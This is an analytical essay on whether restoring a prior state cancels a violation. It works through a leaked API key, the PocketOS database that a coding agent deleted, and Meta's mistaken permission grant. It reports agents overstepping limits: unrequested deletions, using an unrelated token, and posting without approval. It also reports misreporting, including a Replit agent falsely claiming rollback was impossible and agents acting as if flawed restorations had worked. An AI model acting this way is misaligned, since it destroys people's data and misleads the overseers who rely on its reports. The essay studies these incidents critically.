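| Clutch Security | PyPI | Within several hours |
| Truffle Security | GitHub | 43 uses in the first hour |
| Truffle Security | GitLab | 2 uses in the first hour |
| Truffle Security | Bitbucket | None in 48 hours |

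In all the experiments, strangers tried keys on GitHub within minutes. On Docker Hub, Clutch Security saw use within minutes, but Cybenari waited almost a week. Cybenari's figures are the fastest times it recorded, so a typical key may have gone unused for longer. Truffle Security used one repository per site, so its Bitbucket result is only weak evidence that keys there are safe for two days. The company notes that some scanners recognise and avoid decoys, which would make every place in the table look safer than it is.

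### The chance of at least one use

The window of exposure for a leaked key runs from its publication to its revocation. A simple model shows how the length of the window, T, affects the risk. Suppose that strangers' attempts to use the key arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate, r. Divide the window into n short slices. The chance of an attempt in any one slice is about rT/n, so the chance of no attempt in any slice is about (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the slices become shorter, this approaches e^(−rT), where e is the constant 2.718... The chance of at least one use is therefore:

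P = 1 − e^(−rT)

With one attempt every five minutes on average, r is 0.2 per minute. This rate is illustrative, not measured. It gives the following results.

| Time from publication to revocation | Chance of at least one use |
|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 4% |
| 1 minute | 18% |
| 5 minutes | 63% |
| 10 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 99.8% |

The 12-second row comes from a demonstration of a Truffle Security program that checks each upload to GitHub and automatically revokes any GitHub access token it finds. It revoked the token 12 seconds after the upload. Most of the benefit of speed comes in the first few minutes. Shortening the window from 30 minutes to 10 lowers the chance of use by only about 13 percentage points, while shortening it from 10 minutes to 1 lowers it by 68.

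The model fits the Codatus results badly for short windows. At this rate, all 15 of the one-minute repositories would escape about 1 time in 20, so their escape alone does not refute the model. But none of the 15 repositories that stayed public for 12 hours had a visitor in the first 6 minutes either, and under the model the chance of that is about 1 in 66 million. New repositories probably reach the feed that scanners watch only after a delay. If that delay is d, a better formula for the chance of a visit is 1 − e^(−r(T − d)) for windows longer than d, and zero for shorter ones. A six-minute delay removes the risk for a one-minute window but leaves it at about 99% for a 30-minute window. An agent could not rely on such a delay elsewhere, since Cybenari's key on npm lasted less than a minute.

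Attempts are also not independent, since one operation accounted for 126 of the 139 uses that Codatus recorded. If its owner had switched it off that day, most of the activity would have stopped. Counting attempts therefore makes the danger look more evenly spread than it is.

The formula also treats every use as equally bad. When SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group, planted keys on GitHub, almost all the attempts to use them came from a single company. Some people who test leaked keys want to warn the owner. If only 1 attempt in 20 is hostile, hostile attempts arrive once every 100 minutes on average, and the chance of at least one in 30 minutes is about 26%. The 1-in-20 share is also illustrative, and the true share probably depends on what the key opens.

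Finally, T has to run until the key stops working, even if the key is hidden from view earlier. In the Codatus experiment, 38 of the 139 uses came after the repository was private again, from outsiders who had already copied the key. GitHub automatically reported the exposed keys to AWS, but AWS took between 4.5 and 9 hours to restrict them. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* explains that even after that, the restrictions permit actions that an attacker could exploit.

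### What can outlast revocation

Revoking a key stops later requests that use it. Anything a stranger did with the key before then may need separate repair, and some of it cannot be repaired.

The plainest case is data that someone has already read. In early 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 leaked credentials in public workspaces belonging to users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that serves as a personal assistant. One of them opened a healthcare company's entire internal documentation. If a stranger downloaded those documents before the company revoked the credential, the stranger still has them. (Where they include personal data, the law may impose further duties.)

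A stranger can also use a key to make more keys. GitGuardian (2026) describes a flaw in an Amazon coding assistant that could have exposed a developer's AWS credentials, and says an attacker could then have created new keys. In the storage example, a stranger might use the company's key at 10:12 to create a second one, which would still work after the company revoked its own key at 10:30. To find the second key, the company would have to compare its current list of keys with the list from before 10:00. If it revoked only the key it knew about, it would wrongly believe that it had ended the stranger's access.

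Some losses are financial. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes how someone stole an API key from a researcher's compromised machine and used it to run a partner company's AI models. METR was not paying for the usage, so cost did not limit it, and this kind of key could not be given a spending cap. METR noticed the unusual volume, withdrew the researcher's access and replaced all the credentials on the machine. Nothing in its account suggests that an agent leaked the key, but however a key gets out, revoking it does not recover the computing time a thief has already used.

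Copies of the key remain in old commits, in logs and on scanners' computers. These copies are mostly harmless once the key is revoked, but the same files may expose other credentials. Meli and his co-authors found 729 files that each exposed credentials for two or more services. An agent that revokes only the key someone complained about may leave another one working in the same file.

Cryptographic private keys are even harder to deal with. Someone who copies a private key for encrypted email can use it to read any messages they have already intercepted. They can do this on their own computer, so no service can block them. The owner can announce that the key is no longer valid, and other people will stop using it for new messages, but the old messages stay readable.

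### When the logs show that nobody used the key

In the most favourable version of the storage example, the company revokes the key at 10:30, checks the storage service's complete logs, and finds that no stranger used it. After any leak involving an agent, GitGuardian recommends revoking the key at once and then looking for activity from the period when it was exposed.

Good logs can show whether an outsider used the key. Codatus recorded every use of every key, so it could say that no outsider had used the ones from its one-minute repositories. This was easy because nobody had a legitimate reason to use a decoy. A busy website may use a real key for thousands of requests in half an hour, and a stranger's request would carry the same key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes a replacement for such keys, points out that services often cannot tell an agent's actions from those of the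 person it works for. It may be just as hard to tell either of them from a thief, unless the request comes from an unfamiliar address or asks for something unusual.

As under the Privacy Act, the logs also have to record reading, which here means downloads. Logs of use never show who copied the key. Two scanning services, one of them GitGuardian's, found keys in the Codatus repositories and emailed a warning, but Codatus could not connect either service to any recorded use. This gap matters a great deal for a private encryption key but little for an ordinary API key, because a copy of an API key that nobody used before revocation no longer works.

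If the company's logs pass all these tests, restoration has worked about as well as it can. Whether it cancels the violation still depends on what the company means by "cancel."

The agent broke the rule "never publish a credential" when it published one at 10:00, and revoking the credential does not change that. If the company's rule had instead been "no outsider may use our key," the rule would have been satisfied, with the clean logs as evidence. That would be a poor rule to give an agent, however, because compliance would depend on strangers whom the agent can neither see nor control. For a leaked key, what Barke and Murali call the point of no return is the first hostile use, and the agent is unlikely to know when that happens.

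The company comes closest to being able to say the violation is gone when it considers only harm, since no stranger has its files or has run up a bill. But someone still had to examine the logs, issue a new key and fix whatever stopped working when the old one was revoked. After its own incident, METR hired a consultant to check its findings and examined its systems to make sure the thief had taken nothing else. A company whose logs show no misuse may need to do less, but it still has to pay someone to check them.

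Blame is more complicated, because a clean log can result from either speed or luck. An agent that raises the alarm in time for the company to revoke the key within a minute has greatly reduced the risk it created, and it seems fair to give it credit for that. But if the key stayed live on GitHub for 30 minutes and nobody used it, the agent did nothing to prevent its use. Another agent could do exactly the same and cost its company everything in the account. A company deciding whether to trust the agent again should therefore consider how long the key was live and where, as well as whether anyone used it.

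The agent still has a duty to tell the company what it did, and here it must do so before the repair. In many companies the agent can neither revoke the key nor read the storage service's logs, so the favourable case can arise only if it tells someone who can. If the agent instead replaces the key with a placeholder at 10:01 and reports only that the code is clean, the company has no reason to revoke the key, which still works.

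## A database deleted and then restored

A good backup can return deleted data exactly as it was, whereas revoking a leaked key does not make it secret again. If restoring the prior state can cancel any kind of violation, deletion should be the easiest kind to cancel. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small American company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental firms. Railway, which hosted the database, recovered it about two days later. By then PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had published an angry account on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

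### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

The AI Incident Database's page *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April, a Friday. Crane describes these steps:

1. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system where developers can test changes without affecting customers.
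2. It came across a credential that did not match and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database. Nobody had asked for a deletion.
3. It looked for an API token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and says he did not know that it could also delete volumes.
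4. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume. Railway's system asked for no confirmation. The volume held the live database and, according to Crane, all its backups.

The deletion took nine seconds. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog, and prints the same command, so the two firms agree on what the agent did. But Crane says every Railway token has full permissions, while Abdelwahab says tokens with narrower permissions existed but Railway had not made the choice obvious.

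It is less clear which written rule the agent broke. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed rules it claimed to have violated and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A language model's account of its own earlier actions is weak evidence of what caused them. The main rule the agent quoted forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. Crane reads the rule as a ban on destructive operations in general, which is probably what its writers intended. In any case, nobody had authorised the deletion.

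### When the data came back

| Day | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April | The agent deletes the volume in the afternoon. Crane alerts Railway on X within ten minutes. |
| Saturday 25 April | PocketOS runs on a backup that is three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still cannot tell Crane whether it can recover anything newer. |
| Sunday 26 April | Railway recovers the database. |
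| Tuesday 28 April | Railway publishes its account. |

News reports give other figures for how long the recovery took. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026, ABC News) reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, put it at 30 minutes. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* gives an hour. Leib's figure is measured from when Cooper and Crane made contact, and TechRadar's presumably is too. Neither is measured from the deletion, or even from when Railway first heard of it, since Crane's post on Saturday already quotes a reply from Cooper.

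The day of the recovery is also slightly uncertain. Leib places Crane's announcement on Sunday, while *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) dates it to Monday 27 April. Both would be right if Crane posted late on Sunday in America, when it was already Monday in Europe.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage. Crane wrote his post 30 hours after the incident and said in it that his customers were already working again, though with large gaps in their data. The software was therefore probably down for less than 30 hours, while the recent records were missing for longer.

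Reports also differ on how complete the recovery was. Techzine, citing Crane's account to Computing, reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data. That was true on Saturday, but on Tuesday Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was "back up with all their data", and Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as apparently full. Railway had an interest in reporting a full recovery. Crane, who had harshly criticised the company and contacted lawyers, had less reason to exaggerate, and he also announced that Railway had recovered the data.

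### A backup that the customer could not see

The database could be recovered because some backups survived. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up its own. The agent's command had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel.

Other customers could not count on the same recovery. In the Railway support forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April asked whether any snapshot had survived. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked for the kind of recovery that PocketOS had received. The reply was that these were "two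 very different scenarios", because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway keeps snapshots for that purpose.

If the PocketOS agent had deleted the records inside the database instead of the database itself, its conduct would have been no worse, but the data might have stayed lost. The recovery is good evidence about Railway's backups but weak evidence about how careful the agent was.

Railway has since changed its API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, during which the customer can cancel it. Previously, only deletions made through its website had this delay. Abdelwahab describes the aim as moving "the actual point of no return" as far as possible from a single click. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so the delay would have saved him almost all the trouble. It would not help a company that loses its database on a Friday evening and notices on Monday morning.

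### What the recovery did not return

By Sunday, people outside Railway had already spent two days dealing with the deletion, and some of its effects were beyond repair:

- **Saturday's business.** People arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were.
- **Crane's time.** He spent the whole day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.
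- **The customers' time.** Crane says that every one of them was doing emergency manual work.

The recovery did prevent some later harm. On Saturday, Crane expected to spend weeks matching his database to the records of Stripe, which processes PocketOS's payments. Stripe was still billing PocketOS's newest customers, but they were missing from the three-month-old backup. Friday's database included them, so recovering it should have removed most of that work.

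Recovering the database probably also created more work. Since Saturday, the rental firms had been using the old backup, re-entering lost bookings and taking new ones. The recovered database had everything up to Friday afternoon but nothing later. If PocketOS had switched back to it, the weekend's bookings would have been lost. If PocketOS had also copied the weekend's entries across, some customers might have appeared twice, once from Friday's records and once from the re-entered bookings.

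The agent did none of the repair, so any credit for it belongs to other people. Crane restored the old backup, his customers rebuilt their bookings, and Railway recovered the rest. The agent could not have reversed its own command, because Railway's API had no way to undo a deletion at the time.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. By Lemkin's account, the agent then told him that it could not roll the database back. He tried Replit's rollback function himself, and it worked.

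Like Crane, Lemkin got his data back through a person's effort, not the agent's. He needed only a function already available to him, while Crane needed help from his host's chief executive. The agent's statement that recovery was impossible could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because if Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could easily restore.

### What would make it the same database

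When people say that a database is "back", they usually mean its records, which are only part of its state. Railway's *Point in time recovery*, a guide to one of its backup functions, describes a restore that changes other parts. When a customer picks an earlier moment, Railway creates a new service instead of rewinding the existing database. It gives the service a new name and a new volume, and prepares settings copied from the original. The records may be identical, but a program that still points to the old service will keep using the old database.

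*Lost in Recovery*, the study of agents that operate a computer, has a stricter definition of a restored state. It divides a state into an observation, o, which is what appears on the screen, and a hidden part, h, such as the contents of a settings file that is not open. A restoration, R, succeeds only if it meets two conditions:

R = R_O ∧ R_TC

The first condition, R_O, is that the screen looks the same as before. The second, R_TC, is that the computer responds the same way to the same later actions. Suppose action a in the original state s leads to state s′, written T(s, a) = s′. A restored state ŝ meets R_TC if T(ŝ, a) = s′ as well. For a series of actions, each result has to match.

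For example, suppose a database numbers its bookings in order and the last one before a deletion was number 5,000. A restored copy might contain all 5,000 bookings but have lost its counter. The copy would look correct on the screen, but the next time a customer booked a car, it would try to number the booking 1 and fail.

The researchers turned this definition into a test with four stages:

1. An agent completes a task. The researchers replay its actions several times and keep only the runs that succeed every time.
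2. They return to a point in the middle of a run, which becomes the target, and have an agent take it off course.
3. The agent under test tries to get back to the target, in at most 1, 3 or 10 actions.
4. The researchers replay the rest of the original actions. The recovery counts if the task still comes out right and the screen had matched the target.

To check the method, 12 people judged whether restored states matched their targets. The combined test matched their judgments more often than a version without either condition did. The judges agreed with one another 82% of the time, which gives a score of 0.45 after correction for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is only moderate agreement, so even people looking directly at two states often disagree on whether they are the same.

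The last stage is weaker than the definition because it tries only one series of actions. An agent could lose a photograph while getting back to the target, and the test would still pass if the task did not involve the photograph. Being certain that two states are the same would require trying every possible series of later actions, which is impossible for anything as large as a business database.

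The test is even harder to apply to PocketOS. The researchers needed computers that respond identically each time, but activity on a live booking system never repeats exactly. They also had the original state to compare with, whereas at PocketOS the agent had deleted it. PocketOS could compare the recovered database only with traces stored elsewhere, such as Stripe's payment records or customers' emails, so a change that left no trace outside the database could go unnoticed.

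The results suggest that agents should not certify a restoration. When the researchers let agents carry on after an error, even the strongest models rarely returned to the earlier state, and EvoCUA-32B, an openly available model, did so less than 1% of the time. Explicitly telling the agents to return to the target raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average. This fits Abdelwahab's remark that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going.

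Some agents also acted as if an imperfect restoration had worked. In one run, an agent was changing a document's font. After its recovery attempt, another window covered the font menu, but the agent kept scrolling for the right font as though the menu were still open. When the researchers added recovery steps to whole tasks, EvoCUA-32B's success rate fell from about 55% to 52%. Results varied by about as much between runs, so the drop is only weak evidence that a poor restoration can be worse than none.

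### Undoing only one's own changes

Restoring a system's exact earlier state is sometimes the wrong repair. Suppose an agent changes the first line of a shared document at 10:00, and a colleague corrects the second line at 10:03. The agent then realises that its change broke a rule and restores the version from 9:59. This undoes the agent's change but also deletes the colleague's correction, which may be a new violation. The agent should instead restore only the first line, which leaves the document in a state it has never been in before.

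OpenAI has tested whether its models can do this. In the tests, an agent has to revert its own changes at the end of a long session while leaving a simulated user's work alone. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in April. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
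|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.5 achieved perfect reversion nearly three times as often as GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it damaged the user's work almost as often, in roughly 43% of tests. OpenAI describes the scores only briefly, but a perfect reversion probably has to leave the user's work intact. If so, GPT-5.4 Thinking spared the user's work but failed to clean up its own in about 35% of tests, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.5, and nearly all the improvement came from finishing the clean-up. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so these failure rates will be much higher than in ordinary use.

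Avoiding damage and undoing it also appear to be separate skills. In the table, GPT-5.3-Codex was better than its predecessor at avoiding destructive actions but worse on both measures of reversion.

An agent that mistakes someone else's work for its own will revert too much. In a different evaluation, based on internal coding sessions, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 treated existing work as its own more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking did. Almost all the misbehaviour in that evaluation was low severity.

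The figures available for later models mostly measure how well they avoid damage. The corresponding section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, gives no score for reversion. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, avoided overwriting users' data in 83% of tests, against 88% for GPT-5.5. Both models finished the task without overwriting anything in only 44% of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces, where GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. In those tests, the models did not have the usual instructions on when to ask the user for approval. With the instructions, neither model took destructive actions. In a note on its alignment tests, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

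Avoiding deletion matters most when there is no backup. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the model wiped users' home directories in what OpenAI called "a handful" of cases, when people ran it with full access to their computers and without the usual protective barrier. Two developers had complained publicly that their files were gone for good. OpenAI called the deletion "an honest mistake", which may be a fair description of how it happened but doesn't restore the files of someone without a backup.

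### Temporary loss in law

Several computer and data laws explicitly address losses that someone later reverses. None of the laws discussed below treats restoration as proof that no loss occurred.

In the United Kingdom, section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer while intending to impair its operation or hinder access to data, or while being reckless about doing so. Under section 3(5)(c), the impairment or hindrance can be temporary. A person who knowingly locks a company out of its database for two days without permission can therefore commit the full offence, even if every record is restored. The original 1990 version, which covered unauthorised modification of a computer's contents, also applied whether the modification was permanent or temporary.

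Under the law, two days without the data can count as an impairment, but this does not mean that someone committed a crime at PocketOS. Section 3 applies to a person who knows that the act is unauthorised, and Crane neither asked for the deletion nor expected it.

The main American statute on computer crime, section 1030 of title 18 of the United States Code, defines "damage" and "loss" separately. Damage is any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Loss is any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of responding, assessing the damage, and restoring the data to its earlier condition. It also includes revenue lost because of an interruption in service.

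Under this definition, the cost of restoration counts as part of the loss. Victims who sue under the statute often have to show losses of at least $5,000 within one year. If rebuilding bookings costs $50 an hour, an illustrative figure, 100 hours of work would reach that threshold even though the data came back. A quick recovery still reduces the total by shortening the interruption.

A claim against the companies behind the agent would face other obstacles. The most relevant offences require that a person acted knowingly or intentionally, and the statute rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software. Crane's customers might have a stronger claim under their contracts, depending on what PocketOS had promised them.

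European data-protection law comes closest to grading restorations by their quality. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a breach of personal data can consist of loss or destruction as well as disclosure. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, states in its guidelines on breach notification that a security incident that makes personal data temporarily unavailable is also a breach, but planned maintenance is not. The organisation must document every breach. It must also tell the authority unless a risk to people is unlikely, and tell the people themselves if the risk is high.

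In separate examples, the Board applies these rules to ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's data. In three cases, the attackers did not take a readable copy of the data, and the organisation got all or most of it back.

| Organisation | Restoration | Effect in the meantime | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small manufacturer | From a backup, within hours | None on daily business | Document the breach |
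| Agricultural company | Mostly from paper records, in five working days | Minor delays to orders | Document it and tell the authority |
| Hospital | Mostly from electronic backups, in two working days | Cancelled operations and major delays in treatment | Document it and tell both the authority and the patients |

Because the manufacturer made the repair quickly, it does not have to report the breach, but it must still keep a record that includes the facts of the breach, its effects and the steps taken to remedy it. The hospital has heavier duties than the agricultural company, even though it restored its data faster, because patients needed the records more urgently than customers needed their orders.

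PocketOS serves firms in the United States, so the GDPR probably does not apply to it. A European company with the same history would most resemble the agricultural one, because it would have lacked its recent records for about two days and rebuilt bookings by hand while customers waited at the counter. Its duties would also depend on what the missing records were for. A lost booking usually means a delay, but losing a note that a driver needs a car with hand controls could leave the driver unable to travel.

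## Access granted by mistake and then withdrawn

Deleting a permission that an administrator granted by mistake is a more complete restoration than most, and easier to verify. A permission is an entry in a computer system's list of who may do what, so deleting it returns the list to exactly what it was. An administrator who has kept an old copy of the list can check it against the new one line by line, whereas PocketOS had no original database left to compare with the recovered one.

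### Two hours at Meta

In March 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that an AI agent had triggered a major security alert at Meta, the company that owns Facebook. Press accounts give these steps:

1. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum.
2. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse the question. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.
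3. The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, which was wrong. This set off a chain of events that let engineers see company and user data they had no authorisation to see.
4. About two hours later, Meta closed off the access.

The Tech Portal's *Rogue Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data to engineers* (2026) reports that Meta revoked the unintended permissions, among other corrective steps, but has not disclosed what data was visible, how much, or to how many engineers. The agent's advice was probably not the only cause, since The News International's *Meta AI breach*, citing Meta's internal report, mentions other technical failures that made the exposure worse.

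A person took the step that opened up the data. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have prevented the incident by knowing better or making other checks. A disclaimer marked the answer as automated, and Clayton said the employee knew it came from a bot.

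Clayton is right that the agent did not change any permissions. But posting the answer was also an action, and nobody had approved it. If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer who asked for the analysis, that engineer might have noticed the mistake. People who ask for help on a forum are often less able to judge the answer, although this employee could have checked it with a colleague.

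### A right that appears and disappears

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) presents a formal model of permissions that can describe exactly what happens when someone grants a right and then removes it. The model uses an access matrix, a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists that user's or program's rights over that object.

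For example, suppose Dana owns a file of customer records, and Omar is an engineer who has no business reading it.

| | Customer records | Error logs |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Own, read | Read |
| Omar | None | Read |

At 10:00, Dana follows an agent's bad advice and gives Omar the right to read the customer records. At 12:00, she removes it. The matrix is then identical to the one above.

In the model, people change the matrix by running commands. A command first checks that certain rights are present, then carries out basic operations, such as entering a right in a cell or deleting one. A command "leaks" a right r if it can enter r in a cell that did not already contain it. If P is the matrix just before an operation and P′ is the matrix just after, the operation leaks r when, for some user s and object o:

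r ∉ P[s, o] and r ∈ P′[s, o]

The definition compares the matrix immediately before and after a single operation, so later events make no difference. Harrison and his co-authors say explicitly that a command leaks a right even if the same command then deletes it. Dana's command at 10:00 therefore leaks the right to read the customer records, and it still counts as a leak after 12:00.

One of their examples is a command for reading a file indirectly, through another program that has access to it. The command enters the right to read the file in the matrix and immediately deletes that right, leaving the matrix unchanged. They warn against treating this command as if it did nothing, because a real system would copy the file's contents somewhere else between the two operations.

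A leak in this sense can be legitimate. An owner who shares a file with a colleague for the first time also creates a leak, and a system that allowed none would be of little use. The definition establishes only that Omar gained a right, and whether he should have had it depends on the company's rules.

The paper is best known for proving that no algorithm can decide, for every possible permission system, whether a given right could ever leak. For any Turing machine, a simple abstract model of a computer, the proof builds a permission system that imitates it. The system's users stand for the cells of the machine's memory, and their rights stand for the symbols in those cells. One right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever reach that state, so none can determine whether an arbitrary permission system will leak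 a given right.

(Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later reported two errors in the paper. The first is in a proof about how hard it is to check a restricted class of systems, and does not affect the definition of a leak.)

The theorem does not rule out checking a particular system before changing it, so it does not excuse what happened at Meta. But no single program can vet every change an agent might recommend on every system, so a company will discover some mistaken grants only after someone has made them.

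### Withdrawing rights that someone has passed on

Removing Omar's right is not enough if he has already given it to someone else. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) deals with this problem in System R, a database IBM was developing. In System R, the creator of a table can give other users rights over it and choose whether to let them pass those rights on.

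Suppose A creates a table, and the following happens:

- At time 10, A gives B the right to read the table and to pass that right on.
- At time 20, B gives C the same right.
- At time 30, A realises that the grant to B was a mistake and revokes it.

If the system deleted only B's right, C could keep reading the table, and could even give B access again. Griffiths and Wade therefore define revocation so that the permissions end up as if A had never made the grant. If G₁ to Gₙ are the grants in order, and Rᵢ is the revocation of grant Gᵢ, then:

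state(G₁, …, Gₙ, Rᵢ) = state(G₁, …, Gᵢ₋₁, Gᵢ₊₁, …, Gₙ)

In the example, without A's grant at time 10, B has no right to pass on at time 20. B's grant to C would have failed, so C should have no access either. The system therefore has to use cascading revocation, which removes C's right along with B's, and then any rights that C has passed on.

The system records the time of each grant so that the cascade does not remove rights that people hold for other reasons. When A revokes B's right, the system finds the earliest remaining grant that gives B the same right with permission to pass it on. It then cancels any grants of that right that B made before that time, and repeats the process for everyone affected. If B has no such grant left, the system cancels every grant of that right that B made.

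The table below shows how the result changes if B also received the right from D, another user whom A has separately allowed to read the table and pass that right on.

| Other grant to B | After A revokes at time 30 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | B and C lose access | B had nothing to pass on |
| From D at time 15 | B and C keep access | B could have passed on D's grant at time 20 |
| From D at time 25 | B keeps access, C loses it | At time 20, B had only the right that came from A |
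| From C at time 25 | B and C lose access | C's right came from B in the first place |

The second row could surprise A, who may assume that withdrawing the mistaken grant stopped C from reading the table. Griffiths and Wade point out that A cannot predict this result, because A cannot see what other rights B has. They suggest letting users label their grants. If A labels the grant to B, and B passes the right on to C under the same label, revoking A's grant also removes C's right, even if B has another grant from D.

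Lecture slides from Purdue University describe variants that ignore when each grant was made, in order to avoid cascades. Under those rules, C would keep access in the third row too. An administrator who revokes a mistaken grant therefore needs to know which rule the system follows, or check afterwards who still has access.

The equation behind "as if A had never made the grant" compares only the permissions, which determine what people can do from then on. Withdrawing the grant doesn't completely cancel the mistake, because C had access from time 20 to time 30 and could have read the whole table.

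### Copies that revocation does not reach

C could also have copied the table. Griffiths and Wade say they do not try to stop authorised users from copying data into tables that other people can read.

Their system does remove something similar, called a view, which is a saved query that shows the current contents of all or part of a table. If C had created a view of A's table, the cascade would delete it when C lost access. If C had instead copied the rows into a new table, C would own that table, and revoking C's right to the original would not affect it.

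Revocation can also take effect late. System R checks a user's right to a table once per transaction (a group of operations that the database treats as a unit). If C began a long transaction at time 29, C could keep reading until the transaction finished, even though A revoked the right at time 30.

Automated systems can make copies too, without the owner knowing. *Wayback Copilot* (2025), by the security company Lasso, describes how Lasso mistakenly made one of its private GitHub repositories public for a short time. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, saved a copy before Lasso made the repository private again. Lasso then found that Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, could still retrieve the contents.

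Lasso then looked for other repositories with the same problem:

1. It used an archive of GitHub activity to list repositories that belonged to organisations and had been public at any time in 2024.
2. It tried to open each one. If GitHub returned a "not found" error, the repository was no longer public.
3. It searched Bing for saved copies of the missing repositories.
4. It scanned those copies for credentials and for the names of internal software packages.

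Lasso retrieved data from 20,580 repositories in this way and counted 16,290 affected organisations. It found more than 300 keys, tokens and other secrets.

Lasso (2025) announced the findings in a press release that also promoted its products for securing AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. GitHub gives the same error for deleted repositories as for private ones, and some owners may have published their code deliberately and taken it down later, so the total may include repositories that were not made public by mistake. Even if every secret came from a different repository, only about 1.5% of the repositories would have contained one. Amazon disputed being among the affected companies, according to a TechCrunch report in the AI Incident Database, and Lasso removed its references to Amazon's cloud business on legal advice.

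The basic finding, that making something private again can leave a readable copy elsewhere, is less open to doubt, because this happened with Lasso's own repository.

Microsoft rated the problem as low severity and said saving copies was acceptable, but it removed Bing's links to them. People could then no longer open the saved pages, but Lasso reported that Copilot still could. On 14 January 2025, after Microsoft's change, Lasso used Copilot to retrieve code from a repository that was no longer on GitHub.

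At Meta, the data was visible only to employees, so a public search engine is unlikely to have copied it. But an internal search tool or AI assistant that saves whatever employees can open could also keep a copy. If the copied material is a key, the company can replace it, but it cannot replace source code or a customer's messages in the same way.

### If nobody used the permission

Suppose Omar never opened the customer records between 10:00 and 12:00 and didn't notice that he could. Dana might say this was only technically a breach.

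There is a lot to be said for her view. Omar has no copy of the records, and since 12:00 he has had no way to get one. The company does not have to replace anything, as it would after publishing a key. If harm is what matters, it is hard to find any here. (Whether the law compensates people for losing control over their data is a separate question.)

As with the published key, whether Dana broke a rule depends on whether the rule forbids access or only use. If the rule was "Omar must never be able to read the records", she broke it at 10:00. Harrison and his co-authors' definition of a leak fits such a rule, because it depends on whether a right appears, not on what anyone does with it.

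To show that nobody used a mistaken permission, a company would also have to check what rights people passed on while it was in force, not only what they read. In the three-person example, B might never open A's table but still pass the right to C, who copies everything. A log of what B read would be empty, even though C had copied the table.

The public evidence about Meta does not establish that nobody used the access. Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled", which does not cover the company data that was also exposed. The statement could also be true even if an engineer had opened a page of user data, looked at it and closed it. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that, according to Meta, there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. That is weaker evidence than complete logs showing that nobody did.

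The number of people with access also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each engineer independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening the exposed data during the two hours. With n engineers, the chance that at least one opened it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 engineers and 99% for 5,000. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge Meta's reassurance without knowing how many engineers could see the data.

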